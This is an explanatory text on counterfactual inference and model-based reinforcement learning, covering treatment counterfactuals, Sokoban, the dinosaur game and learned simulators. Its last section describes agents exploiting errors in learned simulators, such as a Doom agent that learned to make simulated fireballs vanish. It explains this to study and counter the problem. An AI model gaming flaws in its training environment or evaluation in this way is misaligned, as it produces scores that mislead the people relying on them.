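Someone reviewing a bad outcome often wants to know which decisions to change, and a completely different course of treatment is hard to learn from. In *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021) look for the best alternative sequence of actions that differs from the recorded one in at most k steps.

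Their algorithm first uses the Gumbel-max model to calculate the counterfactual probabilities for every step of the episode. It then works backwards from the end. Let h(s, r, c) be the highest average reward obtainable over the last r steps, starting in state s with c changes still available. It is the larger of two numbers:

- keeping the recorded action a*: R(s, a*) + Σ P(s′ | s, a*) · h(s′, r − 1, c)
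- switching to the best other action a: R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · h(s′, r − 1, c − 1)

Both sums run over the possible next states s′, and P is the counterfactual probability for that step. When no changes are left, only the first option remains. The amount of computation grows in proportion to n²mTk, for n states, m actions, T steps and k changes. With 5 states, 11 actions, 20 steps and 3 changes, this product is 16,500, while there are 1.14 million ways to change exactly three of the 20 actions.

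The researchers' real example had roughly those dimensions and used records of 73 people receiving cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. The state was the severity of the symptoms on a five-point scale, and the action was the theme the therapist chose for the weekly session. With three changes allowed, most patients would have done only slightly better. For one patient in five, the predicted improvement in the total score was more than 3 per cent.

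Tsirtsis and colleagues examined one patient with a predicted improvement of 9.5 per cent. The algorithm mostly recommended replacing sessions on changing thought patterns with sessions on becoming more active, especially around the tenth session, when the patient was getting worse. A clinical psychologist who had worked on the original trial found this sensible, because changing thought patterns is very hard to work on with severely depressed patients. Her opinion supports the recommendation in general, but it cannot confirm the 9.5 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that the usefulness of their results depends crucially on the causal model.

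A sequence of actions that would have worked better in one episode is also not necessarily a better policy. The algorithm knows how the episode turned out, so it can exploit luck, like a player in Pearl's coin game who changes a guess after seeing the coin. Tsirtsis and colleagues note that even a sequence chosen by an optimal policy can look suboptimal in retrospect. A therapist should therefore change her habits only if the same advice recurs across many patients.

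### When the alternative drifts away from the record

The further an alternative course departs from the record, the less the record may reveal about it. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi, Lally and colleagues, 2024) shows exactly when the record stops affecting counterfactual probabilities in the Gumbel-max model. Suppose the patient's recorded condition at some step could have led only to states 1, 2 or 3, while the condition reached under the alternative can lead only to states 7, 8 or 9. The recorded step gives information about the noise for states 1, 2 and 3 but not for the others. The counterfactual probabilities are then the same as for any patient in the condition reached under the alternative.

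The prediction may still be a good average, but it is no longer specific to this patient. To prevent this, Kazemi and colleagues require that every point in the alternative course have some path that leads, within a chosen number of steps, to a point where the record has influence. Their algorithm finds the states that could have followed each recorded step, searches backwards from them for the chosen number of steps, and deletes all other states. It also deletes any action that might lead out of the remaining states, then looks for the best policy using the states and actions that are left.

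A strict limit can rule out every improvement. In one test, an agent crossing a four-by-four grid had fallen into a dangerous square on its third move. With a limit of six steps or fewer, every permitted alternative ended in the same square. With a limit of seven, the agent could reach the goal and do as well as with no limit. In the sepsis simulator, a limit of three steps was enough to find the best alternative for a patient who had neither died nor gone home. For a patient who died, the first few actions mattered most, and changing them led far from the record, so only loose limits helped.

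The requirement is also weak because Kazemi and colleagues count a record as having influence if the recorded and alternative steps share even one possible next state, however unlikely. The complete loss of influence results from the Gumbel-max model, which gives each state independent noise. In a different causal model, the record could still be informative about states 7, 8 and 9.

### Bounds over all compatible models

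Instead of choosing one causal model, researchers can calculate the highest and lowest answers that any compatible model gives. Let p be the probability of the recorded outcome, and q the probability of some outcome under the alternative action. Without further assumptions, the counterfactual probability of that outcome lies between

max(0, (q − (1 − p)) / p) and min(1, q / p)

The patient died on the treatment with 50 per cent survival, so p = 0.5. The other treatment has q = 0.8, so her chance of surviving on it would have been between 60 and 100 per cent. The Gumbel-max model gives 60 per cent. The chance is 100 per cent if the second treatment saves everyone who would die on the first, but in that case, out of every hundred patients, 20 of the 50 whom the first would have saved die on the second.

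Haugh and Singal calculated bounds for a longer process. In their example, an insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a woman's mammograms, she dies of breast cancer, and a court wants to know the probability that screening would have saved her. They treated the unknown parts of the causal model as variables and searched for the values that made this probability highest and lowest. The full problem had more than 10⁴¹ variables. Many of these described impossible events, such as a death from cancer in a healthy patient, and removing them left 16,124. The longest cases, with ten periods, took about two hours to solve.

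Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that if the state is fully recorded and there are no hidden confounders, the bounds can be calculated without a search, using short formulas like the one above. But over a long episode, the ranges can become too wide to be useful. If the chance of a good result is between 0.6 and 1 at each of five steps, the chance of five good results is between 0.08 and 1.

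To narrow the ranges, the researchers assume stability and a second condition, which they call counterfactual monotonicity. Under this condition, the recorded outcome must be at least as likely as it ordinarily is under the alternative action, and an outcome that could have happened but did not must be no more likely than it ordinarily is under that action. The Gumbel-max model can violate monotonicity, and in one small example it raises the probability of such an outcome from 60 to 65 per cent. For the patient above, monotonicity lowers the top of the range from 100 to 80 per cent. A range remains because the researchers apply stability only to the recorded outcome.

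Their algorithm then uses pessimism about the causal model to choose a policy. It calculates each action's value using the least favourable probabilities within the ranges and picks the action with the highest worst-case value. For each environment, the table shows the widths of the ranges averaged over 20 recorded episodes and the worst-case values averaged over 100.

| Environment | Average width of ranges | Worst-case value, robust policy | Worst-case value, Gumbel-max policy |
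|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with reliable moves | 0.08 | 346 | 304 |
| Grid with unreliable moves | 0.55 | −81 | −230 |
| Sepsis simulator | 0.14 | 1,660 | −85 |

The robust policy was certain to win this comparison because its algorithm maximises the quantity in the table. The margin still shows how much the Gumbel-max policy can lose if its causal model is wrong. When the researchers sampled compatible models at random instead, the results were mixed. For a simulated sepsis patient who had died, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average, though neither policy reliably improved on what was recorded. In the grid with unreliable moves, the robust policy often repeated the recorded actions because no change guaranteed a better result.

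These tests assumed that the transition probabilities were known exactly. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) also allows for errors in estimating them. In the grid with reliable moves, the true average return of a target policy was 333. With exact probabilities, the counterfactual bounds averaged 249 and 387. With probabilities estimated from 10,000 episodes, they averaged 183 and 398, and with a million episodes, 241 and 389. More data can bring the bounds close to 249 and 387 but cannot narrow them further, because the remaining gap comes from not knowing the causal model.

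They also returned to the question of how few actions to change, this time requiring a guaranteed improvement. In one episode, an agent walked into a fire. Changing one action avoided the fire on most alternative paths, but none of those paths reached the goal. With two changes, more than 60 per cent of paths reached it, even under an unfavourable causal model. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated how many changes a guaranteed improvement required. A reviewer relying on it might blame a bad result on a single mistake when correcting that mistake alone would not have been enough.

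### Chance and hidden illness

All these models assume that whatever made a patient die on one treatment was already fixed and would have been the same on another. But some of it may be pure chance, in which case a death on treatment A is no evidence about how the patient would have done on treatment B, and the patient's chance of survival on B is 50 per cent.

*Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Lally, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) models the patient's next state as depending on both chance and a hidden factor that stays the same throughout the episode, such as diabetes. The hidden factor can multiply or divide the odds of each next state by at most a number Δ, so with Δ = 2, an ordinary probability of 50 per cent could be anything from 33 to 67 per cent for a particular patient. To choose Δ, the researchers hid each recorded vital sign in turn,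 measured how much the odds changed, and assumed that the hidden factor had no more effect than the most influential vital sign.

They tested this on the sepsis simulator with diabetes hidden but glucose visible, an easier problem than the one on which Oberst and Sontag's learned policy failed. The recorded doctors acted at random half the time, so there was plenty of room for improvement. Final rewards ranged from −10 for death to 10 for discharge. For ten diabetic patients, the algorithm predicted an average worst-case gain of 3.4 points, and the actual gain was 7.4. For ten patients without diabetes, it predicted a worst-case loss of 0.5 points, but the actual gain was 5.0. Results varied widely between patients, so these averages are rough. Still, a hospital that required a predicted gain would have rejected a policy that helped the patients without diabetes.

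## From Sokoban to the dinosaur game, where agents learn by re-running their own past

An agent can improve its policy with predictions that are right only on average, and it can get these predictions by re-running real episodes in a model with different actions. This corrects some of the model's errors about the noise. It also tests every alternative under the same random events, so random differences between episodes cannot hide the effect of an action.

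### Inferring the puzzle from a finished game

Buesing and colleagues tried this with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player cannot pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Their version has a 10-by-10 grid and three boxes, and allows 50 moves. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes onto a target, loses 1 for each box it pushes off, and gets 10 more for solving the puzzle. At every move, each square outside the agent's immediate surroundings looks empty with probability 0.9, whatever is on it.

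The starting layout is part of the noise because the agent does not influence it. Fixed rules then determine how each move changes the grid. The agent sees only about a tenth of the layout at a time, but the chance that a distant wall stays hidden for the whole game is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5 per cent. The agent therefore cannot tell at the start what puzzle it is facing, but a program can usually reconstruct the puzzle afterwards.

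Counterfactually-guided policy search, the researchers' algorithm, makes use of this in four steps.

1. The agent plays a game in the real environment and records what it saw and did.
2. A neural network uses the whole record to infer the starting layout.
3. The program plays ten new games from that layout in simulation.
4. The agent trains on the new games, giving each a weight proportional to exp(G), where G is its return. A game that scores one more point counts 2.7 times as much.

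The policy still sees only the masked grid in these replays, so it has to learn moves that work without knowing the layout.

The researchers first checked whether the inferred layouts were good enough to predict the scores of three policies, which ranged from almost perfect to almost random. They trained separate networks to infer the layout from the first 0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 recorded moves of a player that moved at random, and ran each policy on more than 100,000 of the resulting layouts.

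When the network received no moves, it had to generate layouts from scratch, and the predicted scores were far off. Many of the generated puzzles were unsolvable, because a solvable puzzle must satisfy constraints that span the whole grid. The error shrank as the network received more moves, and the predictions were accurate when it received full episodes.

Importance sampling failed on the same records, with a relative error above 0.8 for all three policies. The random player chose among five actions at each step, so its chance of matching a given sequence of 50 moves was about one in 10³⁵.

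The agent also learned better from the inferred layouts. Counterfactually-guided policy search outperformed a version that trained on invented layouts and another that inferred the layout from the first observation alone.

### What the Sokoban agent got for free

The researchers gave the program the true rules for how moves change the grid, what the agent sees and what it earns. They trained the inference network on the real layouts, which the agent never saw. In the replays, an expert policy they had trained beforehand made some of the moves, though its share declined over time.

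The algorithm also outperformed an ordinary reinforcement learning method that used the same amount of real play but did not have the rules. The comparison with the version that used invented layouts is fairer, because that version had the rules too. It shows that inferring the circumstances from a real episode works better than inventing them, provided that the rules are right and the inference is accurate.

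Buesing and colleagues warn that with inaccurate inference, an agent can attribute a bad outcome to its action when the cause was bad luck, which makes the alternatives look too good. For example, after the delivery robot takes 120 seconds by the main corridor, the correct prediction for the side corridor is 125 seconds. If the robot wrongly rules out a shift change and attributes the delay to a bed in the main corridor, it will predict 80 seconds. If it makes this mistake after every slow trip, it will expect the side corridor to take 80 seconds on average instead of 98.

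### Editing an episode instead of inventing one

Most agents have to learn the rules of their environment as well. Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, propose doing this with a counterfactual world model. An ordinary world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. A counterfactual world model also takes in what really happened at that moment:

- ordinary world model: P(s′ | s, a)
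- counterfactual world model: P(s′ | s, a, o), where o is the recorded state, action and next state

They compare the difference to generating a picture versus editing one. In a game where birds appear at random, an ordinary model has to predict whether a bird comes next, while a counterfactual model can copy the bird from the record and change only what depends on the player's action.

Kim and colleagues proved that the number of examples needed to learn a counterfactual model does not depend on how complicated the environment's randomness is, provided the set of candidate models includes the right one. An ordinary model also has to learn the distribution of that randomness, so its worst-case error is larger if the randomness takes many possible values or affects the next state much more than the action does.

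The simplest way to train a counterfactual model is on pairs of outcomes that share the same chance events but follow different actions. A simulator can produce these pairs by reusing its random numbers. Because this isn't possible in the real world, the researchers also developed a method that uses ordinary recordings and tested it on a dinosaur game.

### Using the alternatives as a baseline

The agent uses the alternatives to improve its policy with a policy-gradient method. Let z be the gradient of log π(a | s), the direction to move the policy's parameters to make the chosen action more probable. The oldest such method, REINFORCE, moves the parameters by G · z, where G is the return after the action, so actions followed by high returns become more likely. This update is correct on average but very noisy, because a lucky episode reinforces whatever the agent happened to do.

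The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b and move by (G − b) · z. The average of z over the policy's actions is zero, because making some actions more likely makes others less likely. A baseline that does not depend on the chosen action therefore leaves the average update unchanged but can remove much of the noise.

The researchers' method, REINFORCE Look Back, starts from a state in a recorded episode and generates m − 1 alternative continuations. The agent chooses new actions in each, but the luck is that of the real episode. Together with the real continuation they form a group of m, and the update for that state is

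(1/m) Σ (G_j − b_j) · z_j

where b_j is the average return of the other m − 1 continuations. The full update adds these up over the steps of the episode, discounting later ones. An earlier method called REINFORCE leave-one-out, or RLOO, uses the same formula but gives every continuation its own luck.

### A guessing game with a lot of luck

A simple game shows how much this matters. The agent sees a number c between −10 and 10 and answers with a number a in the same range. Its reward is

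σ² − (c − a − u)²

where the luck u is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The average reward is −(c − a)², so the best policy is to repeat the number it sees, which earns zero on average.

Suppose σ = 30 and the number is 3. The agent answers 5 and wonders whether 3 would have been better.

| Luck | Reward for 5 | Reward for 3 | Gain from answering 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = 20 | 416 | 500 | +84 |
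| u = −20 | 576 | 500 | −76 |

Neither row is a good guide by itself. With u = 20, for example, an answer of −10 would have earned 851, though it is a terrible answer in general. But the two gains average 4, which is exactly how much better an answer of 3 is than an answer of 5.

With the same luck for both answers, the gain is 4u + 4, which has a standard deviation of 120. If each answer gets its own luck, the standard deviation of the gain is about 1,800. Reducing the standard error to 4 takes 900 comparisons with shared luck and about 203,000 with separate luck.

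Kim and colleagues measured the variance of the whole update for an agent that answers at random.

| Method | Variance, σ = 0.1 | Variance, σ = 30 | Variance, σ = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, real game | 70.6 | 18,794 | 268,276 |
| RLOO, learned world model | 70.5 | 18,539 | 265,281 |
| Look Back, exact counterfactuals | 70.6 | 1,551 | 5,989 |
| Look Back, learned counterfactual model | 70.6 | 1,551 | 5,987 |

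Sharing luck makes no difference when there is almost none, but at σ = 60, Look Back reduces the variance by a factor of 45. The learned models also differed in bias, the error that remains no matter how many updates the agent averages. At σ = 60, the bias was 1.79 times the size of the correct update with the ordinary world model and 0.003 times with the counterfactual model.

After ten million plays at σ = 30, Look Back with exact counterfactuals averaged a reward of −15.0, compared with −38.9 for RLOO, both with groups of four. Answering at random scores about −73.

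### Why the choice of causal model does not bias the update

Causal models that fit the same data can disagree about single cases, but Look Back's average update is the same under all of them.

Suppose again that half of all patients survive on one treatment and 80 per cent on another. The table shows three causal models that fit these rates, with 1 for survival and 0 for death.

| How luck affects the two treatments | Survive only on the second | Survive only on the first | Average gain from the second | Variance of the gain |
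|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the same way | 30% | 0% | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Independently | 40% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| In opposite ways | 50% | 20% | 0.30 | 0.61 |

The average gain is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 under every model, because the average of a difference is the difference between the averages. The choice of model still affects how quickly an agent learns which treatment to prefer. The agent learns more slowly if luck that helps one treatment hurts the other than if each treatment's luck is independent.

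Kim and colleagues proved that this also holds for long episodes, under several conditions. The counterfactuals must be exact for some causal model that reproduces the environment's transition probabilities. The luck at each step must be independent of the luck at other steps and of the policy. The alternative continuations must draw their actions afresh, because a baseline that depended on the real action would distort the update.

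They tested the result on RiverSwim, a small problem where an agent must swim against a current to reach a large reward. They modelled the agent's luck in several ways that give the same transition probabilities but different counterfactuals, including the Gumbel-max model that Oberst and Sontag used for sepsis. The average update pointed in almost exactly the right direction every time. Sharing luck roughly halved the variance with every model when the agent's policy was near the best one, but gave no consistent improvement when the agent chose its actions at random.

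The proof does not cover a hidden factor that persists throughout an episode, such as a patient's unrecorded diabetes. Such a factor makes the luck at different steps dependent and may also influence the recorded actions. The researchers leave this case to future work.

### When sharing luck helps and when it hurts

Sharing luck removes the part of the return that no action could have changed, but it works less well when the best action depends on luck. Kim and colleagues separate these two effects of luck. Let V(u) be the average return over the policy's actions when the luck is u.

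- σ_luck is the standard deviation of V(u), which measures how much luck raises or lowers the return whatever the agent does.
- σ_inter is the largest standard deviation of G − V(u) for any fixed choice of actions, which measures how much luck changes the effect of acting one way instead of another.

With exact counterfactuals, Look Back is guaranteed to have no more variance than RLOO if

σ_luck ≥ (1 + √(m + 4)) · σ_inter

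For groups of four, luck has to outweigh the interaction by a factor of 3.8. This requirement is conservative, because in the guessing game at σ = 30, the variance fell by a factor of 12 even though the ratio for an agent answering at random is only 2.1 to 2.3.

The researchers also built a game in which sharing luck should increase variance. The agent chooses between two actions, one slightly better on average, but chance usually decides which does better in a given round. The researchers can also add a second random amount to the return, the same for both actions. Without this shared amount, Look Back had 3.45 times the variance of RLOO. The two methods had equal variance when the shared amount was 1.58 times as large as the interaction between action and chance, as the theory predicts. When it was three times as large, Look Back had about a third of RLOO's variance.

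The same effect limits the useful size of a group. Every continuation in a group depends on the same random draw, so adding more continuations cannot average out its effect. In the guessing game, with a fixed total number of continuations, groups of four to eight gave the lowest variance, and groups of 64 gave nearly three times as much.

A learned model also introduces bias, but the researchers proved a limit on it. For each state,

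size of the bias ≤ z_max · η

where z_max is the greatest possible length of z, and η is the average error in the model's predictions of the alternatives' expected returns. If the predictions are off by 0.1 points on average and z never exceeds 1, the average update for that state is off by at most 0.1.

For a model trained on pairs with the same luck, the upper bound on the total bias halves when the number of pairs quadruples. But it roughly quadruples when the episodes become twice as long, because errors accumulate along each continuation and the update sums over more states. The bound also requires the training pairs to cover the situations that the alternative continuations reach, which is a form of overlap.

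### The dinosaur game

In the dinosaur game built into Google's Chrome browser, a running dinosaur has to avoid cacti and birds. Jumping avoids almost every obstacle in the original, so Kim and colleagues changed the game so that the player must jump over cacti and low birds, duck under birds at middle height and ignore high ones. The agent earned 1 point for passing an obstacle and lost 1 for hitting it.

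They trained a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture through a series of small steps. They used only ordinary recordings, with no pairs that shared the same randomness. To edit a recorded frame, they ran the steps backwards to find the noise that would have produced it, then forwards again with a different action. In theory, this can give exact counterfactuals even if the model is wrong about how often each kind of noise occurs, because the noise comes from the real frame.

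The edited frames were good but imperfect. Where a new obstacle entered the screen, they differed from the recorded frame by 2.3 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, compared with 9.6 for frames the same model generated from fresh noise. Over eight decisions in a row, about one edited frame in ten had a missing or invented obstacle.

The researchers trained each policy in fifteen separate runs and tested it on 100 new games per run. The table gives averages over the runs.

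| Training method | Obstacles hit | Standard deviation between runs | Decisions before first collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, real game | 7.3% | 14.2 | 104 |
| Look Back, real game | 3.3% | 0.4 | 114 |
| RLOO, ordinary world model | 7.9% | 14.1 | 98 |
| Look Back, counterfactual model | 3.8% | 1.2 | 109 |

The agents trained with the counterfactual model hit about half as many obstacles on average as those trained with the ordinary one, but the difference of 4.1 percentage points has a standard error of about 3.7, so it could be due to chance. With the ordinary model, the collision rate averaged 7.9 per cent with a standard deviation of 14.1. Since a collision rate cannot fall below zero, at least one run must have had a rate far above the average. For example, fourteen runs at about 4.3 per cent and one at about 58 would produce these figures.

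The benefit may therefore come mainly from avoiding an occasional disastrous run, and fifteen runs are too few to measure how often those happen. This explanation has some support, because RLOO had the same wide spread in the real game as with the learned model, while Look Back had a narrow spread in both.

Proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that uses no counterfactuals, also hit 3.3 per cent of obstacles, with a standard deviation of 0.9, so the game does not show that agents need Look Back to play well. The counterfactual model reduced the amount of real play needed for training because it generated three of the four continuations in each group. Training took about 320,000 decisions in the real game, plus 150,000 recorded decisions for the model, compared with 1.28 million for Look Back without a learned model. However, the counterfactual model increased the computing time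 for a hundred updates from seven minutes to 75.

The researchers also looked for a hidden source of bias. The noise recovered from a frame should contain no trace of the real action, but a small classifier could identify the action from this noise 98 per cent of the time. If the trace reached the edited frames, the baseline would depend on the real action. It apparently did not reach them, since a classifier given the edited frames was right 53 per cent of the time, no better than the 55 per cent it achieved from the preceding frame and the new action alone. Direct measurements detected a small bias early in training and none later.

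### Baselines that need no edited episodes

Counterfactual credit assignment, which Thomas Mesnard and colleagues proposed in 2020, removes luck without generating alternatives. It learns to predict the return using information from later in the episode, and uses that prediction as the baseline. Later events can reveal what the agent did, so a penalty during training discourages the use of information that depends on the action.

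The penalty does not guarantee success. In Kim and colleagues' guessing game at σ = 30, the method had a variance of 8,465, compared with 21,122 for plain REINFORCE, but its bias was 2.2 times as large as the correct update.

When several agents share a reward, what each one receives depends partly on what the others do. Jakob Foerster and colleagues published a method in 2018 that deals with this, called COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients). It compares the value of an agent's action with the average value of all the actions that agent might have taken, while holding the other agents' actions fixed.

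Kim and colleagues compared COMA with Look Back in a guessing game where 8, 20 or 60 agents all receive the same reward. After ten million reward evaluations, Look Back did better at all three group sizes. COMA needed about 20 extra evaluations per agent in each round, compared with three for Look Back. The test put COMA at a disadvantage because it normally uses a learned estimate of the values and does not have to play out every alternative.

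### Training on invented experience

Another approach adds alternative episodes to the training data and lets an ordinary algorithm learn from the mixture. In *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics*, Pitis, Creager and Garg create these episodes by recombining parts of recorded scenes that do not affect each other at that moment, without predicting anything new. If two billiard balls are far apart, for example, their program can combine one ball's movement from one recording with the other ball's movement from another. A thousand recorded moments with three independent parts can yield up to a billion combinations.

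The program has to recognise when the parts are independent and reject combinations in which they would interact, for example because the balls would collide. In a version of the video game Pong with 25,000 recorded moments, adding an equal amount of recombined data raised the average success score from 13.2 to 43.8, while data from an ordinary world model raised it only to 18.5. Pitis and colleagues warn that misjudging which parts are independent can create impossible experiences and make the agent worse.

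Lu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual-Based Data Augmentation*, instead learn a causal model and use it to generate the outcomes of other actions. They assume that increasing the noise always moves the next state in the same direction. An outcome at the 90th percentile for the recorded action would therefore have been at the 90th percentile for any other action, so the data determine a single outcome for each action. This is the same assumption as patients keeping their rank when the dose changes, and it may be false.

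Lu and colleagues' method did better than all the alternatives they tried at balancing a pole on a moving cart, especially with few recordings. They also applied it to sepsis records, where the learned policy had a higher estimated value than the physicians' policy. But they acknowledge that they cannot verify the policy's true effect without a real-world experiment.

Programs that generate experience also have to choose which actions to try. Nguyen, Pham Van and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Known*, look for actions that the recorded policy rarely took, since common actions would add little to the data. They then discard the most extreme ones, which could lead to noisy predictions or useless states. This filter is necessary because the model has the least evidence about the actions that would add most to the data.

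## Policies that exploit errors in a learned simulator

An agent that trains inside a learned simulator can raise its score by getting better at the task or by exploiting the simulator's errors. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) reports such exploitation in a learned copy of Take Cover, a level of the shooting game Doom. Monsters throw fireballs from the far end of a room, and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An average of 750 over 100 games counts as solving the level.

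The researchers recorded 10,000 games by an agent that moved at random. They trained one neural network to compress each frame into 64 numbers and another to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. They then trained a small policy entirely inside this world model and tested it in the real game.

In early runs, the policy learned to move in a way that kept the simulated monsters from firing. Sometimes a fireball began to form anyway, and the agent made it vanish by moving. No movement has this effect in the real game.

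### Adding randomness to the copy

The world model assigns a probability to each possible next frame and draws one at random. A temperature setting controls how random the draw is. At a low temperature the model almost always produces the most likely frame, and raising the temperature makes unlikely frames more common. Ha and Schmidhuber trained policies at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games.

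| Temperature | Average score in the copy | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random movement scores 210 in the real game, and the best entry on the public leaderboard at the time scored 820. The policy trained in the least random copy survived almost the full minute in that copy but did slightly worse than random movement in the real game.

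At a temperature of 0.1, the simulated monsters never fire, whatever the agent does, because the model never switches from a future without fireballs to one with them. The agent therefore doesn't learn to dodge. At higher temperatures, fireballs appear unpredictably, so the agent can still survive by dodging but not by a trick that depends on the model responding in one exact way. Too much randomness makes the simulated game so hard that the agent learns less, which may be why the score in the real game fell again at 1.30.

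Scores in the learned simulator fell steadily as the temperature rose, so a researcher who trusted them would have chosen the worst of the five policies. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify the best one only by testing the policies in the real game.

### Why training finds the errors

Model exploitation occurs when a policy improves in a model only because of the model's errors, so the improvement disappears in reality. Suppose the delivery robot trains in a simulator learned from its own trips. The simulator is accurate except at one fire door, which was open the few times the robot passed it. In the simulator the robot can always get through, and a route that uses the door takes 60 seconds, but in reality the door is usually shut. The error hardly affects the simulator's average accuracy, because few recorded trips went near the door, but training will teach the robot to take that route on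 every trip.

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, trace the problem to the usual practice of training a simulator to be accurate on average over the recorded states. A policy's real performance depends instead on the states that the policy reaches. The direction of an error also matters. If the simulator makes a good route look slow, the policy avoids it and performs slightly worse, but if the simulator makes an impossible route look fast, the policy tries to take it as often as it can. This is the overstatement that comes from picking the best of many estimates, and it is worse here because a policy can return to the same error at every step.

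Errors that change at random from one simulated episode to the next do less harm. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the predicted rewards have random errors that average zero, the REINFORCE update is still right on average, and more simulated episodes reduce the extra noise. More episodes do not help with the fire door, because the simulator makes the same mistake every time.

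*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses a broader definition, under which a model is exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. With J for the expected return in reality and Ĵ for the expected return in the model, this means that for some policies π and π′

J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

The paper proves that if an agent can adjust its action probabilities freely, every model ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to their real returns, unless it ranks all policies correctly or values them all equally. The proof considers small changes to a policy. If some change raises the return in the model but lowers it in reality, the model ranks the policies before and after the change in the wrong order. If no change does this, the model must rank all policies correctly or value them all equally. The result holds even among policies close to the best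 one.

The theorem says nothing about size, though. The wrongly ranked policies may differ by a trivial amount, and training may never come across them.

### How far a small error can spread

The simulation lemma, introduced by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, bounds the error in a policy's value when the model is slightly wrong at each step. Let δ be the total-variation error, the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states after any action in any state. Suppose the model's rewards are correct and lie between 0 and 1. Every value then lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. For a fixed policy, let E be the largest difference, over all states, between the model's value and the true value.

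- **The next state.** The model puts a share δ of the probability on the wrong states. Their values differ from those of the right states by at most 1/(1 − γ), so this contributes at most γδ/(1 − γ).
- **Everything after it.** Wherever the agent lands, the model's value for that state can be wrong by up to E, which contributes at most γE.

Adding these gives E ≤ γδ/(1 − γ) + γE, and solving for E gives

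E ≤ γδ / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 99. Values in this task range from 0 to 100, so the bound guarantees almost nothing for a model that is 99 per cent right at every step.

Part of this weakness comes from the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that it charges the full error again at every step, even for episodes in which the model and reality have already parted. After t steps, at least a share (1 − δ)ᵗ of the probability is still in the right place. Counting this way gives

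E ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

which is 100 − 50.25 = 49.75 in the same example. No better bound is possible, because some models are wrong by exactly this much. For example, suppose a robot earns 1 point per step but has a 1 per cent chance at each step of falling down a staircase, after which it earns nothing. A model that leaves out the staircase values the policy at 100, and its true value is 50.25.

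As with errors in value estimates, an agent that chooses its policy with the model can lose up to twice as much, so the guaranteed limit on its loss rises back to 99.5 points. To guarantee that a value is within one point of the truth, δ would have to be about 0.0001. Nobody can check this from records, because δ is the worst error over all states and actions, including those missing from the records.

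A shorter horizon helps much more. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses the tight bound to calculate how far ahead an agent can safely plan. Suppose δ = 0.01 and the designers will accept a wrong ranking unless the two policies differ by more than one point both in the model and in reality. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), can then be at most 11 steps, compared with 100 in the example above.

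### Short rollouts

The simplest remedy is to simulate only a few steps at a time. Michael Janner and colleagues' model-based policy optimisation, or MBPO, does this. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, explains that it starts short simulated episodes, or rollouts, from states the agent really visited, so that errors have little time to build up. An agent can estimate the return from a rollout of k steps as

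r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₖ)

where V is its own estimate of the value of the state it has reached. With δ = 0.01, the chance that the rollout has parted from reality is at most 5 per cent after 5 steps and 14 per cent after 15, but it can reach 63 per cent after 100.

However, this makes the agent rely more on V, which can also be wrong. With γ = 0.99 and k = 5, 95 per cent of any error in V carries over into the estimate.

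*Dream-MPC* (2026) gives some evidence that short horizons work. In a task where an agent swings up a two-part pendulum, a trained policy's model predicted returns close to the real ones. The researchers think this is probably because the agent looks only a short way ahead and replans at every step. They tested only one task, with ten episodes for each of three training runs, so the result may not hold in harder tasks.

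### Penalties for uncertainty

An agent can also avoid situations where its model is unreliable. One way to find them is to train several models on the same records, each with different initial parameters, and see where their predictions differ. Two methods from 2020 use such an ensemble.

MOPO, by Tianhe Yu and colleagues, lowers the predicted reward:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here r̂ is the predicted reward, u is the largest standard deviation any model in the ensemble gives for its prediction, and λ sets the weight given to u. The agent trains on r̃ as though it were the real reward.

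In MOReL, by Rahul Kidambi and colleagues, if two models' predictions for an action differ by more than a chosen threshold, the simulated episode jumps to a state that it can never leave, with a large negative reward. The agent therefore learns to avoid unfamiliar situations.

Suppose the delivery robot is choosing between the side corridor and the lift. It has never used the lift, and it has five models that predict its travel times.

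| | Five predictions (seconds) | Average | Standard deviation | Average plus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side corridor | 95, 97, 98, 99, 101 | 98 | 2 | 100 |
| Lift | 60, 80, 90, 100, 120 | 90 | 20 | 110 |

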